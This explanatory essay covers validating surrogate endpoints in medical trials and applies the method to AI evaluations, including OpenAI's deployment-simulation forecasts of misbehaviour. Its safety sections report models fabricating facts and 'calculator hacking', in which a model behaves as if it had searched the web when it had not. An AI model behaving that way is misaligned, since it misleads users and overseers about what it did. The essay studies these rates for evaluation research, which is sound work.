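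A group's average mortality depends on the risk of death at each surrogate value and on the share of patients with that value. Under Prentice's condition, the risks are the same in the treated and untreated groups. Only the shares can differ, so a treatment that does not affect the surrogate cannot affect mortality. The invented heart drug in the previous section fails the test because, among patients without an arrhythmia, 5% of the treated die and only 2% of the untreated.

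Real surrogates rarely meet the condition fully, because it requires them to capture all of the treatment's effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

It is also hard to prove that a surrogate meets this criterion, because researchers would have to show that no treatment effect remains after they account for the surrogate. In practice, they often look for a remaining effect and declare success when they don't find one. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* describes a single throat cancer trial in which researchers tested whether treatment still affected five-year survival after they accounted for whether the cancer had returned or the patient had died within two or three years. Every p-value was above 0.10, and they concluded that the surrogate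 satisfied the criterion. By this reasoning, a small trial validates a surrogate more easily than a large one, because it is less likely to detect any remaining effect.

Even a large trial can give the wrong answer if something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model leaves out such common causes. Suppose half of all patients are strong and half are frail. Tumours shrink in everyone who takes a certain drug, but only in the strong patients without it. The drug has no effect on survival. With or without it, 20% of strong patients and 40% of frail patients die, so overall mortality is 30%. Among patients whose tumours shrank, however, 20% of the untreated die, because they are all strong, and 30% of the treated die, because half of them are frail.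 A researcher who compared only these patients would wrongly conclude that the drug had a deadly side effect. With other numbers, the same bias can hide a real side effect.

### The share of the effect explained

If a surrogate captures only part of a treatment's effect on the outcome, researchers can try to estimate how much it captures. *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) describes a method that Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992. Researchers first estimate β, the treatment's effect on the outcome. They then add the surrogate to the regression and estimate βₛ, the treatment's remaining effect. The share explained by the surrogate is 1 − βₛ/β. If a drug changes the log death rate by −0.20, and by −0.08 after adjustment for the surrogate, the share is 60%.

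The share is hard to estimate because β is in the denominator and trials often estimate β imprecisely. If the standard error of β in this example is 0.08, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to −0.04. Even if researchers knew that exactly 0.12 of the effect ran through the surrogate, the share could be anywhere from 33% to 300%.

The share of the treatment effect that a surrogate explains can also be negative, so it isn't really a share. The invented heart drug raises mortality by 2.2 percentage points overall and by 3 points among patients with the same arrhythmia status, so the formula gives 1 − 3/2.2, or −36%. Newer methods from causal inference can define the quantity more carefully, but *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) notes that they rest on assumptions nobody can test. The paper considers Prentice's criteria still important as concepts,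 but says they have not led to convincing claims for any surrogate.

### Why association among patients is not enough

A very strong individual-level association can exist alongside treatment effects that point in opposite directions. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a simple example. Let X be 1 for fit patients and 0 for unfit ones, let Z be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and score both measures so that higher is better:

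- surrogate = Z + 10X + random noise
- outcome = −Z + 10X + random noise

The treatment raises everyone's surrogate by one point and lowers everyone's outcome by one point. Yet the correlation between surrogate and outcome is 0.94 if half the patients are fit, half receive the treatment, and the noise in each measure has a standard deviation of 1. Fitness moves both measures so much that the treatment's opposite effects barely lower the correlation.

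Buyse and colleagues describe another reason the two kinds of association can differ, which they consider arguably the most important: doctors also see the surrogate and act on it. If a drug leaves more patients with residual cancer, those patients may receive more aggressive treatment afterwards and live just as long. The effect on survival then disappears, even if the surrogate is on the causal path.

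### Comparing effects across trials

Around 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed using past trials to check whether treatments' effects on the surrogate predicted their effects on the final outcome. Researchers can use this method without knowing how a treatment works.

Each trial gives one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and another of its effect on the outcome. In cancer trials, these estimates are usually natural logarithms of hazard ratios, so 0 means no effect and a negative number means a benefit. For example, a hazard ratio of 0.75 becomes −0.29. Researchers can show the pairs of estimates from many trials in a scatter plot, with one point per trial.

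The points are only estimates, and luck affects them in an awkward way. The same patients supply both numbers, so if chance puts healthier people in the treated group, the drug looks better on both measures. That can create a pattern across trials when the true effects are unrelated. Luck that affects only one of the two numbers does the opposite and blurs a real relationship. Researchers therefore use a model that separates sampling error from real differences between treatments. In one version, which Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) set out in *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints*, the model for trial i has three lines:

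- estimated effect on the surrogate = αᵢ + sampling error
- estimated effect on the outcome = βᵢ + sampling error
- βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ and βᵢ are the true effects, and the model allows the two sampling errors in a trial to be correlated. The last line is the relationship of interest. Its slope, λ₁, is the expected change in the effect on the outcome per unit change in the effect on the surrogate, and εᵢ is the part of treatment i's effect on the outcome that its effect on the surrogate does not predict.

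The trial-level R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in true effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate account for. Suppose the true effects on progression have a standard deviation of 0.30 across trials, the slope is 0.5, and ε has a standard deviation of 0.08. The predictable variance is (0.5 × 0.30)² = 0.0225 and the unpredictable variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, so R² = 0.0225/0.0289, or 0.78. Correlating the estimates without accounting for sampling error could give a much lower figure, about 0.54 with independent standard errors of 0.08 for progression and 0.10 for death.

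Simple regressions also treat the effect on the surrogate as if researchers had measured it exactly, which is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the prediction. Bujkiewicz and colleagues found that different models predicted the average outcome almost equally well, but models that left out some of the uncertainty could give overoptimistic predictions. A useful check is to remove one trial, fit the model to the rest, predict the removed trial's effect on the outcome, and repeat for every trial.

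### How strong is strong enough?

The German agency IQWiG has published cut-offs for the trial-level correlation R, the square root of R². As Kemp and Prasad describe them, a surrogate has proven validity if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for R is at least 0.85, and a proven lack of validity if the upper limit is 0.7 or less. Otherwise, the surrogate's validity is unclear.

Kemp and Prasad call these values arbitrary but useful as a rule of thumb. They also point out that a correlation of 0.7 is weaker than it sounds, because an R² of 0.49 means that effects on the surrogate explain less than half of the variation in effects on survival. According to Taylor and colleagues, agencies have no international agreement on a minimum. Researchers often apply the cut-offs more leniently than IQWiG does, by comparing them with the best estimate of R and ignoring the confidence interval.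 Even on that basis, one review found a high correlation for only 15 of 65 pairings of a cancer surrogate with survival.

A fixed cut-off is also weak because R² depends on how much the past treatments varied in their effects on the surrogate. In the invented example, suppose the true effects on progression had a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.30, with nothing else changed. R² would drop from 0.78 to 0.28, although the surrogate would predict the effect of any particular treatment just as accurately.

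Some researchers accept weaker evidence for provisional use. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) describes the criteria one group used when it submitted evidence on multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The surrogate was minimal residual disease, the cancer cells that remain after treatment. If the trial-level association fell short, the surrogate could still qualify for a lower grade, "reasonably likely", provided that the odds ratio for the association among individual patients was above 3 and its confidence interval excluded 1, the value for no association.

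### The surrogate threshold effect

A doctor can't tell from a correlation what to expect from a particular drug. To predict whether the drug will help, researchers can calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit in the final outcome at a stated level of confidence.

Suppose past trials of some class of cancer drugs give the line

log hazard ratio for death = 0.02 + 0.5 × log hazard ratio for progression

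and predictions from this line have a standard deviation of 0.10. That figure could combine the 0.08 of real variation between treatments in the earlier example with 0.06 of uncertainty about the line itself, since 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.10². The upper 95% limit of a prediction is 1.96 × 0.10 = 0.196 above the line. To predict a benefit with confidence, that upper limit has to be below 0, the value for no effect. Writing x for the log hazard ratio for progression:

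0.02 + 0.5x + 0.196 < 0, so x < −0.432

The threshold is a hazard ratio for progression of about 0.65 (e^−0.432). The drug has to reduce the rate of progression by at least 35% before researchers can be confident that it reduces deaths at all.

| Hazard ratio for progression | Predicted hazard ratio for death | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.75–1.11 |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.68–1.00 |
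| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.59–0.88 |

On this evidence, a drug with a ratio of 0.80 probably helps, but the interval also includes an 11% increase in the death rate.

This calculation is simpler than a real one in several ways, most of which make the threshold too easy to reach. It treats the new trial's effect on progression as exact. If the trial's estimate of 0.65 had a confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.82, allowing for that uncertainty would move the threshold to about 0.61. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes plenty of past trials. With only ten, it should be about 2.3, which would also move the threshold to 0.61. The calculation uses the same prediction error for every drug, although real predictions become less certain for effects unlike those in past trials. It also assumes that the new drug behaves like the old ones.

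Wheaton and Bujkiewicz report that NICE considered a threshold hazard ratio of 0.77 for recurrence-free survival when it appraised pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, for patients who had had surgery to remove melanoma. The drug's ratio was 0.57, below the threshold, which supported the company's case that the drug would also prolong life.

Kemp and Prasad object that researchers may try many thresholds until one appears, by chance, to predict survival. This criticism is fair when researchers search for a cut-off, but weaker when they choose the model in advance and calculate a single threshold from its prediction limits, as in the example.

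### Kidney function, a surrogate that did well

GFR slope, the rate at which kidney function changes over time, has some of the strongest trial-level evidence in medicine. Taylor and colleagues pooled individual patient data from 66 randomised trials and found that treatment effects on the slope over three years predicted treatment effects on kidney failure with an R² of 0.97 (interval 0.82 to 1.00). Even the lower limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91, well above IQWiG's stricter cut-off.

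The fitted line predicts that a treatment that slows the loss of GFR by 0.75 units a year (millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size) will lower the rate of kidney failure by 23%. If a treatment doesn't change the rate of GFR loss, the line predicts little or no effect on kidney failure, with a hazard ratio between 0.91 and 1.01.

Part of this success comes from overlap between the surrogate and the outcome it predicts. The researchers' definition of "kidney failure" included patients whose GFR fell below 15 or whose blood creatinine doubled, and doctors use creatinine to estimate GFR. When the researchers left out the doubling of creatinine, R² was 0.92, but the interval widened to 0.56–0.99.

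Small changes to the surrogate also affected how well it predicted the outcome. Many kidney drugs cause an immediate change in GFR that differs from their long-term effect. When researchers left out this early phase and measured only the later slope, R² for the original outcome fell from 0.97 to 0.55. A validation result therefore applies only to the precise measurement tested, and "kidney function" in general is too vague to validate.

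### Tumour disappearance in breast cancer

Some patients with early breast cancer take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the removed tissue, the patient has had a pathological complete response. Doctors learn this within months, but a recurrence may take years to appear.

Buyse and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Individual patients who had a complete response had less than half the rate of recurrence or death of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.44). But across the trials, treatment effects on complete response explained almost none of the variation in effects on recurrence or death (R² 0.03, confidence interval 0.00 to 0.25).

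Defenders of the surrogate replied that 12 trials were too few and their treatments too similar to reveal a relationship. Conforti, Pala and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint*, then collected 54 trials with 32,611 patients. R² was 0.14 for disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and 0.08 for overall survival. When the researchers left out each comparison in turn and predicted it from the rest, these figures fell to 0.07 and 0.02.

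The threshold effect was also discouraging. In a future trial of average size, a drug would have to multiply the rate of complete response by 5.19 before researchers could confidently predict better disease-free survival, and none of the trials had achieved more than 3.0. The analysis produced no threshold for overall survival at that trial size. In a very large trial with 800 events, the thresholds fell to 1.67 for disease-free survival and 1.51 for overall survival, which looks much more achievable. However, the regression assumes that results scatter less around the line as trials get larger. If treatments differ in how much a complete response improves survival, a larger trial won't remove that uncertainty, and the lower thresholds are too optimistic.

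The best evidence that complete response is itself a poor surrogate comes from comparing it with another surrogate. Conforti, Nekljudova and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials*, analysed individual data on 12,247 patients from 11 trials. Complete response again predicted overall survival poorly, with an R² of 0.07 (0.00 to 0.48). The ASCO Post's *Distant Disease–Free Survival as a Surrogate for Overall Survival* reports a second analysis with the same numbers of trials, comparisons and patients, so it very probably used the same data. Its surrogate was the time until the cancer appears elsewhere in the body or the patient dies. The R² was 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00), so the trials evidently contained enough information to reveal a good surrogate.

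Distant disease-free survival has an advantage because it counts deaths, which are also the final outcome. It takes longer to observe, and it was a weak surrogate in cancers with hormone receptors, where R² was 0.33 or lower.

It is still uncertain why complete response predicts so little, but arithmetic explains part of it. Suppose that 30% of patients without a complete response relapse within five years, compared with 15% of those with one. If a drug raises the complete response rate from 20% to 30%, the relapse rate should fall only from 27% to 25.5%, even if each extra response lowers the risk of relapse as much as the others do. A difference of 1.5 percentage points is hard to detect, and the drug's other effects could easily outweigh it. Those effects can also help patients in ways that the surrogate doesn't measure. In a trial called GeparTrio, the experimental treatments improved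 survival even though complete response rates did not differ.

A similar problem arises in lung cancer. *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* reports a trial-level R² of 0.10 across 12 trials. But the complete response rate never differed between treatment groups by more than 10 percentage points, so those trials provide little evidence about the effect of a large improvement.

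The FDA still accepts complete response in early breast cancer as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this position statistically ambiguous but clinically defensible, because a patient's response can help doctors choose the next treatment.

### New drug classes and new treatments

Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins but appears to be less predictive with fibrates, another class of cholesterol drugs. The line that researchers fit to past trials includes the average side effects of the drugs in those trials, so it may be less accurate for a new class with different side effects.

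Suppose that, in the invented cancer example, a new class of drugs slows progression as much as the old class does but also raises the death rate by 16% through infections, which adds 0.15 to the log hazard ratio for death. The true line's intercept rises from 0.02 to 0.17, and the threshold falls from 0.65 to 0.48. A researcher with data only from the old class could not know this. Duvelisib, the PI3K inhibitor, had a hazard ratio for progression or death of 0.40. The original invented line would predict a hazard ratio for death of 0.65, with an upper limit of 0.79, but the actual estimate after five years was 1.06.

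A surrogate can also stop working while the drug class stays the same. Advanced colorectal cancer was long the best example of progression-free survival predicting overall survival. Buyse and colleagues cite an R² of 0.98 from 10 trials run when patients had few options after their cancer progressed. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.68. As better treatments became available after progression, the time before progression had less influence on how long patients lived.

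Even the individual-level association may differ between drug classes. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely patients' progression and survival times were related, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.52 for chemotherapy, with or without antibodies, and 0.91 for newer targeted drugs. The higher figure may change, because doctors had followed patients on the targeted drugs for a shorter time.

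Starting again with each new treatment class would be safest, but a new class has few completed trials. One compromise is a model that gives each class its own line but assumes the lines are similar. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) develops such a model, in which the estimate for a class with few trials is based partly on data from the other classes.

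Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, ask how likely a new treatment is to cause harm despite a good result on the surrogate. They estimate how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome has varied across completed studies, then simulate many versions of the relationship that a new study might have. Their estimate of the risk is the share of simulations in which the treatment worsens the outcome. This is more cautious than assuming that the old relationship still holds, but the simulated variation comes from past studies, so the estimate can still be too low for a drug with a side effect that no earlier drug had.

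### What validation consumes

Testing whether a measure predicts the outcome mainly requires many completed trials, and having more patients doesn't make up for having too few trials. Simon and colleagues report a trial-level correlation of 0.75 between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.76. The standard formula gives this interval for 8,065 independent data points, which is the number of patients. But the study had only 21 treatment comparisons, and for 21 data points the formula gives an interval from about 0.47 to 0.89.

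The formula also shows roughly how many comparisons are needed to pass IQWiG's stricter test. If the observed correlation is 0.95, about 15 are enough to put the lower limit above 0.85, but a correlation of 0.90 requires about 86. The comparisons should include treatments with both small and large effects, or there will be little variation for the surrogate to predict.

Every trial has to measure the same thing. The breast cancer trials used several definitions of complete response, some covering cancer in the lymph nodes and others only cancer in the breast. They also differed in what they counted as a recurrence. Researchers can apply one definition to every trial if they have individual patient data, but they have to persuade the trials' owners to share the data.

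Each trial also needs enough final outcomes. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of a log hazard ratio is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. The breast cancer trials averaged 91 deaths, which gives a standard error of 0.21. An estimated hazard ratio of 0.85 would have a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.28, too wide to show whether the treatment helped. Waiting for more deaths can take years. According to Buyse and colleagues, it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients with HER2-positive early breast cancer to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

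Researchers can't get data from some of the completed trials they need. Kemp and Prasad describe five reviews that searched exhaustively for relevant cancer trials. The reviewers identified 684 trials and could get usable data from 352. If trials with disappointing survival results are harder to find, the surrogate will look like a better predictor of survival than it is.

Taylor and colleagues call validation a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers want a surrogate when they lack final outcomes but need final outcomes to validate it. Medical researchers get around this by using older treatments to validate a surrogate for newer ones. If an AI developer uses past changes to its models in the same way, running more test prompts on a single change will not make up for having too few changes.

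## Comparing AI evaluation scores with deployment outcomes

AI developers can validate evaluation scores the way the kidney and cancer researchers validated surrogate endpoints, as long as someone can count what happens after deployment. Each change to a prompt, a filter or a model would take the place of a drug trial. A company that changes its product every week could measure dozens of changes in a year, recording each one's effect on the evaluation score and on the deployment outcome.

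The fullest account of how to compare evaluation scores with deployment outcomes uses commercial outcomes. Several safety studies also compare test scores with a harder outcome, but most don't show whether improving the score improves the outcome.

### Four ways to call an evaluation valid

Schultzberg separates four claims that people may mean when they call an evaluation valid. In the most common check, developers compare an automated judge's grades for single answers with those of human graders. Many evaluations use such a judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Another check is whether a benchmark ranks a set of models in the same order as people do. The other two claims are individual-level validity and trial-level validity, and a team deciding whether to release a change needs the latter.

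Even perfect agreement between an AI judge and human graders would not show that evaluation scores predict deployment outcomes. For example, both could correctly find that a support agent's new replies are more accurate, but if the replies are also longer and customers stop reading them, the agent will solve fewer problems.

An individual-level association between scores and outcomes also does not show that raising the scores would improve the outcomes. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents made 1,255 attempts to write software tests that would catch a known bug. Automated judges graded how well each agent had worked, without seeing the correct fix that decided whether the attempt succeeded. Adding the largest judge's grades to predictions based on the attempt's cost and whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code raised the chance of ranking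 a random success above a random failure by 5 percentage points. Grades from the four smaller judges made no detectable difference. Attempts that the largest judge graded higher were therefore somewhat more likely to succeed, but a developer could train an agent to look more methodical, and its grades might rise without it catching any more bugs.

Schultzberg proves that neither individual-level nor trial-level validity implies the other, using an invented example for each direction. In one, every change raises users' scores by either 1 or 2 points and affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But a higher score improves the outcome for half of the changes and worsens it for the other half. The outcome always moves by 1 point, and its direction is unrelated to the size of the score gain, so a team that knows the gain can only guess whether the change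 helped.

In the opposite example, each change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, so the score gain predicts the effect on users perfectly. But each user's score is a noisy measurement, so among users with the same score, those who received the new version still do better on average, and Prentice's condition fails.

AI teams can rarely test the individual-level condition because evaluations usually score a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks, while the outcomes come from users who never saw those answers.

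### Two hundred changes to a support agent

Schultzberg uses a hypothetical customer support agent to show how a team could decide when to skip a live test. An automated judge scores sampled replies on whether they resolve the customer's problem within company policy. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is resolved, with no transfer to a human and no further contact within seven days. The company has records of 200 past changes, including each change's measured effect on the score and its effect on resolutions in an A/B test.

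Across changes, the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on the score and 0.3 on resolutions, and the true R² between the two sets of effects is 0.6. The company measures the score effects with a standard error of 1 point and the resolution effects with one of 0.3. Real differences therefore make up 80% of the variance in the measured score effects (4/(4 + 1)) and 50% of the variance in the measured resolution effects (0.09/(0.09 + 0.09)). The company observes an R² of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, which might lead it to abandon a fairly good evaluation.

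Subtracting the known measurement noise corrects most of this, but the corrected figure is still imprecise at a realistic sample size. When Schultzberg simulated 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, uncorrected estimates were too low by 0.37 on average. Corrected estimates were nearly right on average but were typically off by about 0.17 in either direction.

The average change in the example raises the score by 0.5 points and resolutions by 0.05. For a new change, the best prediction is

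effect on resolutions = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured score gain − 0.5)

and true effects scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.216. Suppose the company will skip the A/B test only if there is at most a 10% chance that the change does no good or does harm. The prediction then has to be at least 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.277 points, above zero. That requires a score gain of 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05)/0.093 = 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect for this evaluation.

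By the same reasoning, the company can drop any change that lowers the score by more than 3.02 points. About 14% of changes exceed the upper threshold and 6% fall below the lower one, so about 80% still need an A/B test. If the company halves the standard error of the evaluation, the upper threshold falls to 2.36 points. If the true R² is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the upper threshold rises to 4.84 points, and fewer than 3% of changes can skip the test.

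The arithmetic assumes that one relationship holds for all the changes. In another simulation, Schultzberg gave one change in five a weaker link between score and outcome. The estimated R² of 0.34 was almost exactly right, but 26% of the changes released under the rule failed to help users, far above the 10% limit it was meant to guarantee. The same problem would arise in a drug class where a few drugs have an unsuspected side effect.

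### A judge that is harder on the new version

Adding more test questions reduces noise in the score, but it can't remove bias in the judge. Suppose a change raises the share of correct replies from 63% to 65%, and the judge passes 90% of correct replies and 5% of incorrect ones. If it treats both versions alike, it reports a gain of 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign. Now suppose it passes only 87% of the new version's correct replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The pass rates are then:

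- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A true gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25. A judge that is too generous to the new version can also make a harmful change look like a gain. One possible cause of such uneven grading is that some language models favour their own answers. A safety test might have the same problem if its grader recognised an old model's standard refusals but missed a new model's gentler ones.

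A larger set of questions would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. To correct it, people can label samples from both versions so that the team can estimate the judge's accuracy on each. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs between the versions by at most 3 points, the reported loss of 0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2.

### A test on headlines

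Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from 183 experiments by Upworthy, a media site that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Noise should have hidden only about a third of the relationship, but the corrected R² was 0.023. A headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to be used without a live test, so every headline would still need one.

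This result is little evidence about evaluations in general, because a clarity score was never a promising surrogate for clicks. A headline that tells readers exactly what they will get may lose clicks by doing so. The result is mainly reassuring about the method, since a rule for skipping tests should skip none when the score is almost uninformative.

Clicks and resolved support requests are commercial outcomes, not safety outcomes. Even for commercial decisions, some companies use tests only to screen out bad versions. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), engineers first try out customer service agents in simulated conversations. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations have caught faults such as failed calls to other software. But the engineers replace any tool that could change a customer's records with a stand-in, so they can't see what the real tool would do.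 Whether to deploy an agent still depends on results with real customers.

### Predicted and observed misbehaviour

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) is the safety research closest to this framework. The researchers try to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT. They take users' conversations with the previous model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write that reply instead. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about using a tool. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

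OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates of misbehaviour were close to observed ones. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others regardless of the model. GPT-5.4 presented facts it had made up in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5. A forecaster who knew only which kinds were common would do well. Predicting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better on the measure the researchers had chosen in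 advance.

The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The previous model did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the behaviour to become much rarer, when it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

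Predicting the change from one model to the next is closer to what trial-level validation requires. The researchers compared nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, which gives 27 changes. They also checked a more traditional test, made of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses that test in its launch decisions. These are some of the results for the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, with the first two columns per 100,000 replies:

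| Type of content | Real conversations | Simulation | Failures on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 → 11.4 | 19.7 → 12.0 | 7.7% → 0.0% |
| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 3.9% → 6.7% |
| Self-harm | 5.0 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 5.5 | 4.7% → 1.3% |

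Across all 27 changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. Someone tossing a coin would get 16 or more right about one time in five. Three of the misses on the difficult prompts were ties, because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism. Among the 13 changes where the real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts got 7.

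The size of a change was harder to predict than its direction. In the published rates, simulated and real changes have a correlation of about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale. That is an R² of about 0.36, compared with 0.83 for the rates themselves.

This is the closest the safety studies here come to trial-level evidence, but it is much weaker than the equivalent in medicine. There were only three releases, and the nine results from each release come from the same pair of models. At the first release, for example, failures on the difficult prompts rose for all eight kinds of content that had any, and at the second they fell for all eight. The real rates rose for some kinds of content and fell for others both times. So the 27 comparisons contain much less information than 27 separate trials would.

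The researchers also did not randomly assign users to models. They compared conversations from different months, when users may have been asking for different things. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between successive models. Some of the apparent effect of a release may therefore come from changes in users' requests, or from adjustments that OpenAI made between releases.

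The outcome is also a count of bad replies, not of people harmed by them. The same graders produced both the predicted and observed rates, so any misbehaviour they overlook is missing from both.

### Ranking models and forecasting rare answers

Outside researchers cannot usually see a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll tried the same approach with about 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat collection, dating from 2023 and 2024. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, they ranked five OpenAI models by the rate on WildChat and again by the rate in real use. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.57.

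This agreement in ranking could help someone choose between existing models, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained one of them to do better on WildChat. The errors in the predicted rates were also about 37 times larger for misbehaviour that tends to arise in longer tasks with tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies on WildChat and compared the order with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations. The correlation was 0.97 for the 11 models in both rankings, but the comparison did not include any deployment outcomes. The researchers point out that both tests may measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, more than the serious misbehaviour that Petri is meant to find.

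A model that almost always refuses a question may occasionally answer it, and some dangerous answers are so rare that an ordinary test would miss them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each of several hundred questions. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities grow as questions are added, and extends the trend to a much larger number of questions.

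"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. It checked the forecasts against more questions that a language model had written from the same instructions, not against questions from real users. The result suggests that a small test can roughly predict the level of risk in a larger test of the same kind. A developer would still need to know whether real users ask similar questions, and whether training that lowers the forecast also lowers the number of harmful answers those users receive.

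### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some people worry that language models could help people with little training make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this concern. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

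Benchmarks gave reason to expect a large effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%.

In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. Those with language models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Much stronger models have come out since,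 so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with current ones.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of OpenAI's releases. But the trial measured only one effect on a hard outcome. Pairing it with the benchmark study, a separate experiment, gives one point on a scatter plot, which is not enough to show whether larger benchmark gains go with larger laboratory gains. Researchers could start to find out by repeating both experiments with each new generation of models.

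Laboratory success is also only an indirect measure of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found that language models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This link is the forecasters' judgement, and no trial has measured it.

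Raman and colleagues discuss a medical study in which models did far worse with members of the public than alone. The study is also evidence about the level of performance in deployment. A better test could close half of the gap between the two results. In that half, accuracy dropped from 95% to 83% when patients wrote the questions instead of doctors, and then to 64% when the exchange became a conversation.

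A benchmark can predict the benefit of switching models even if models score lower with users than on the benchmark. If every model lost the same number of points with users, the difference between any two models would be the same in both settings. The study doesn't establish that the loss is the same for different models, and the loss would probably shrink if a developer trained a model to ask patients better questions.

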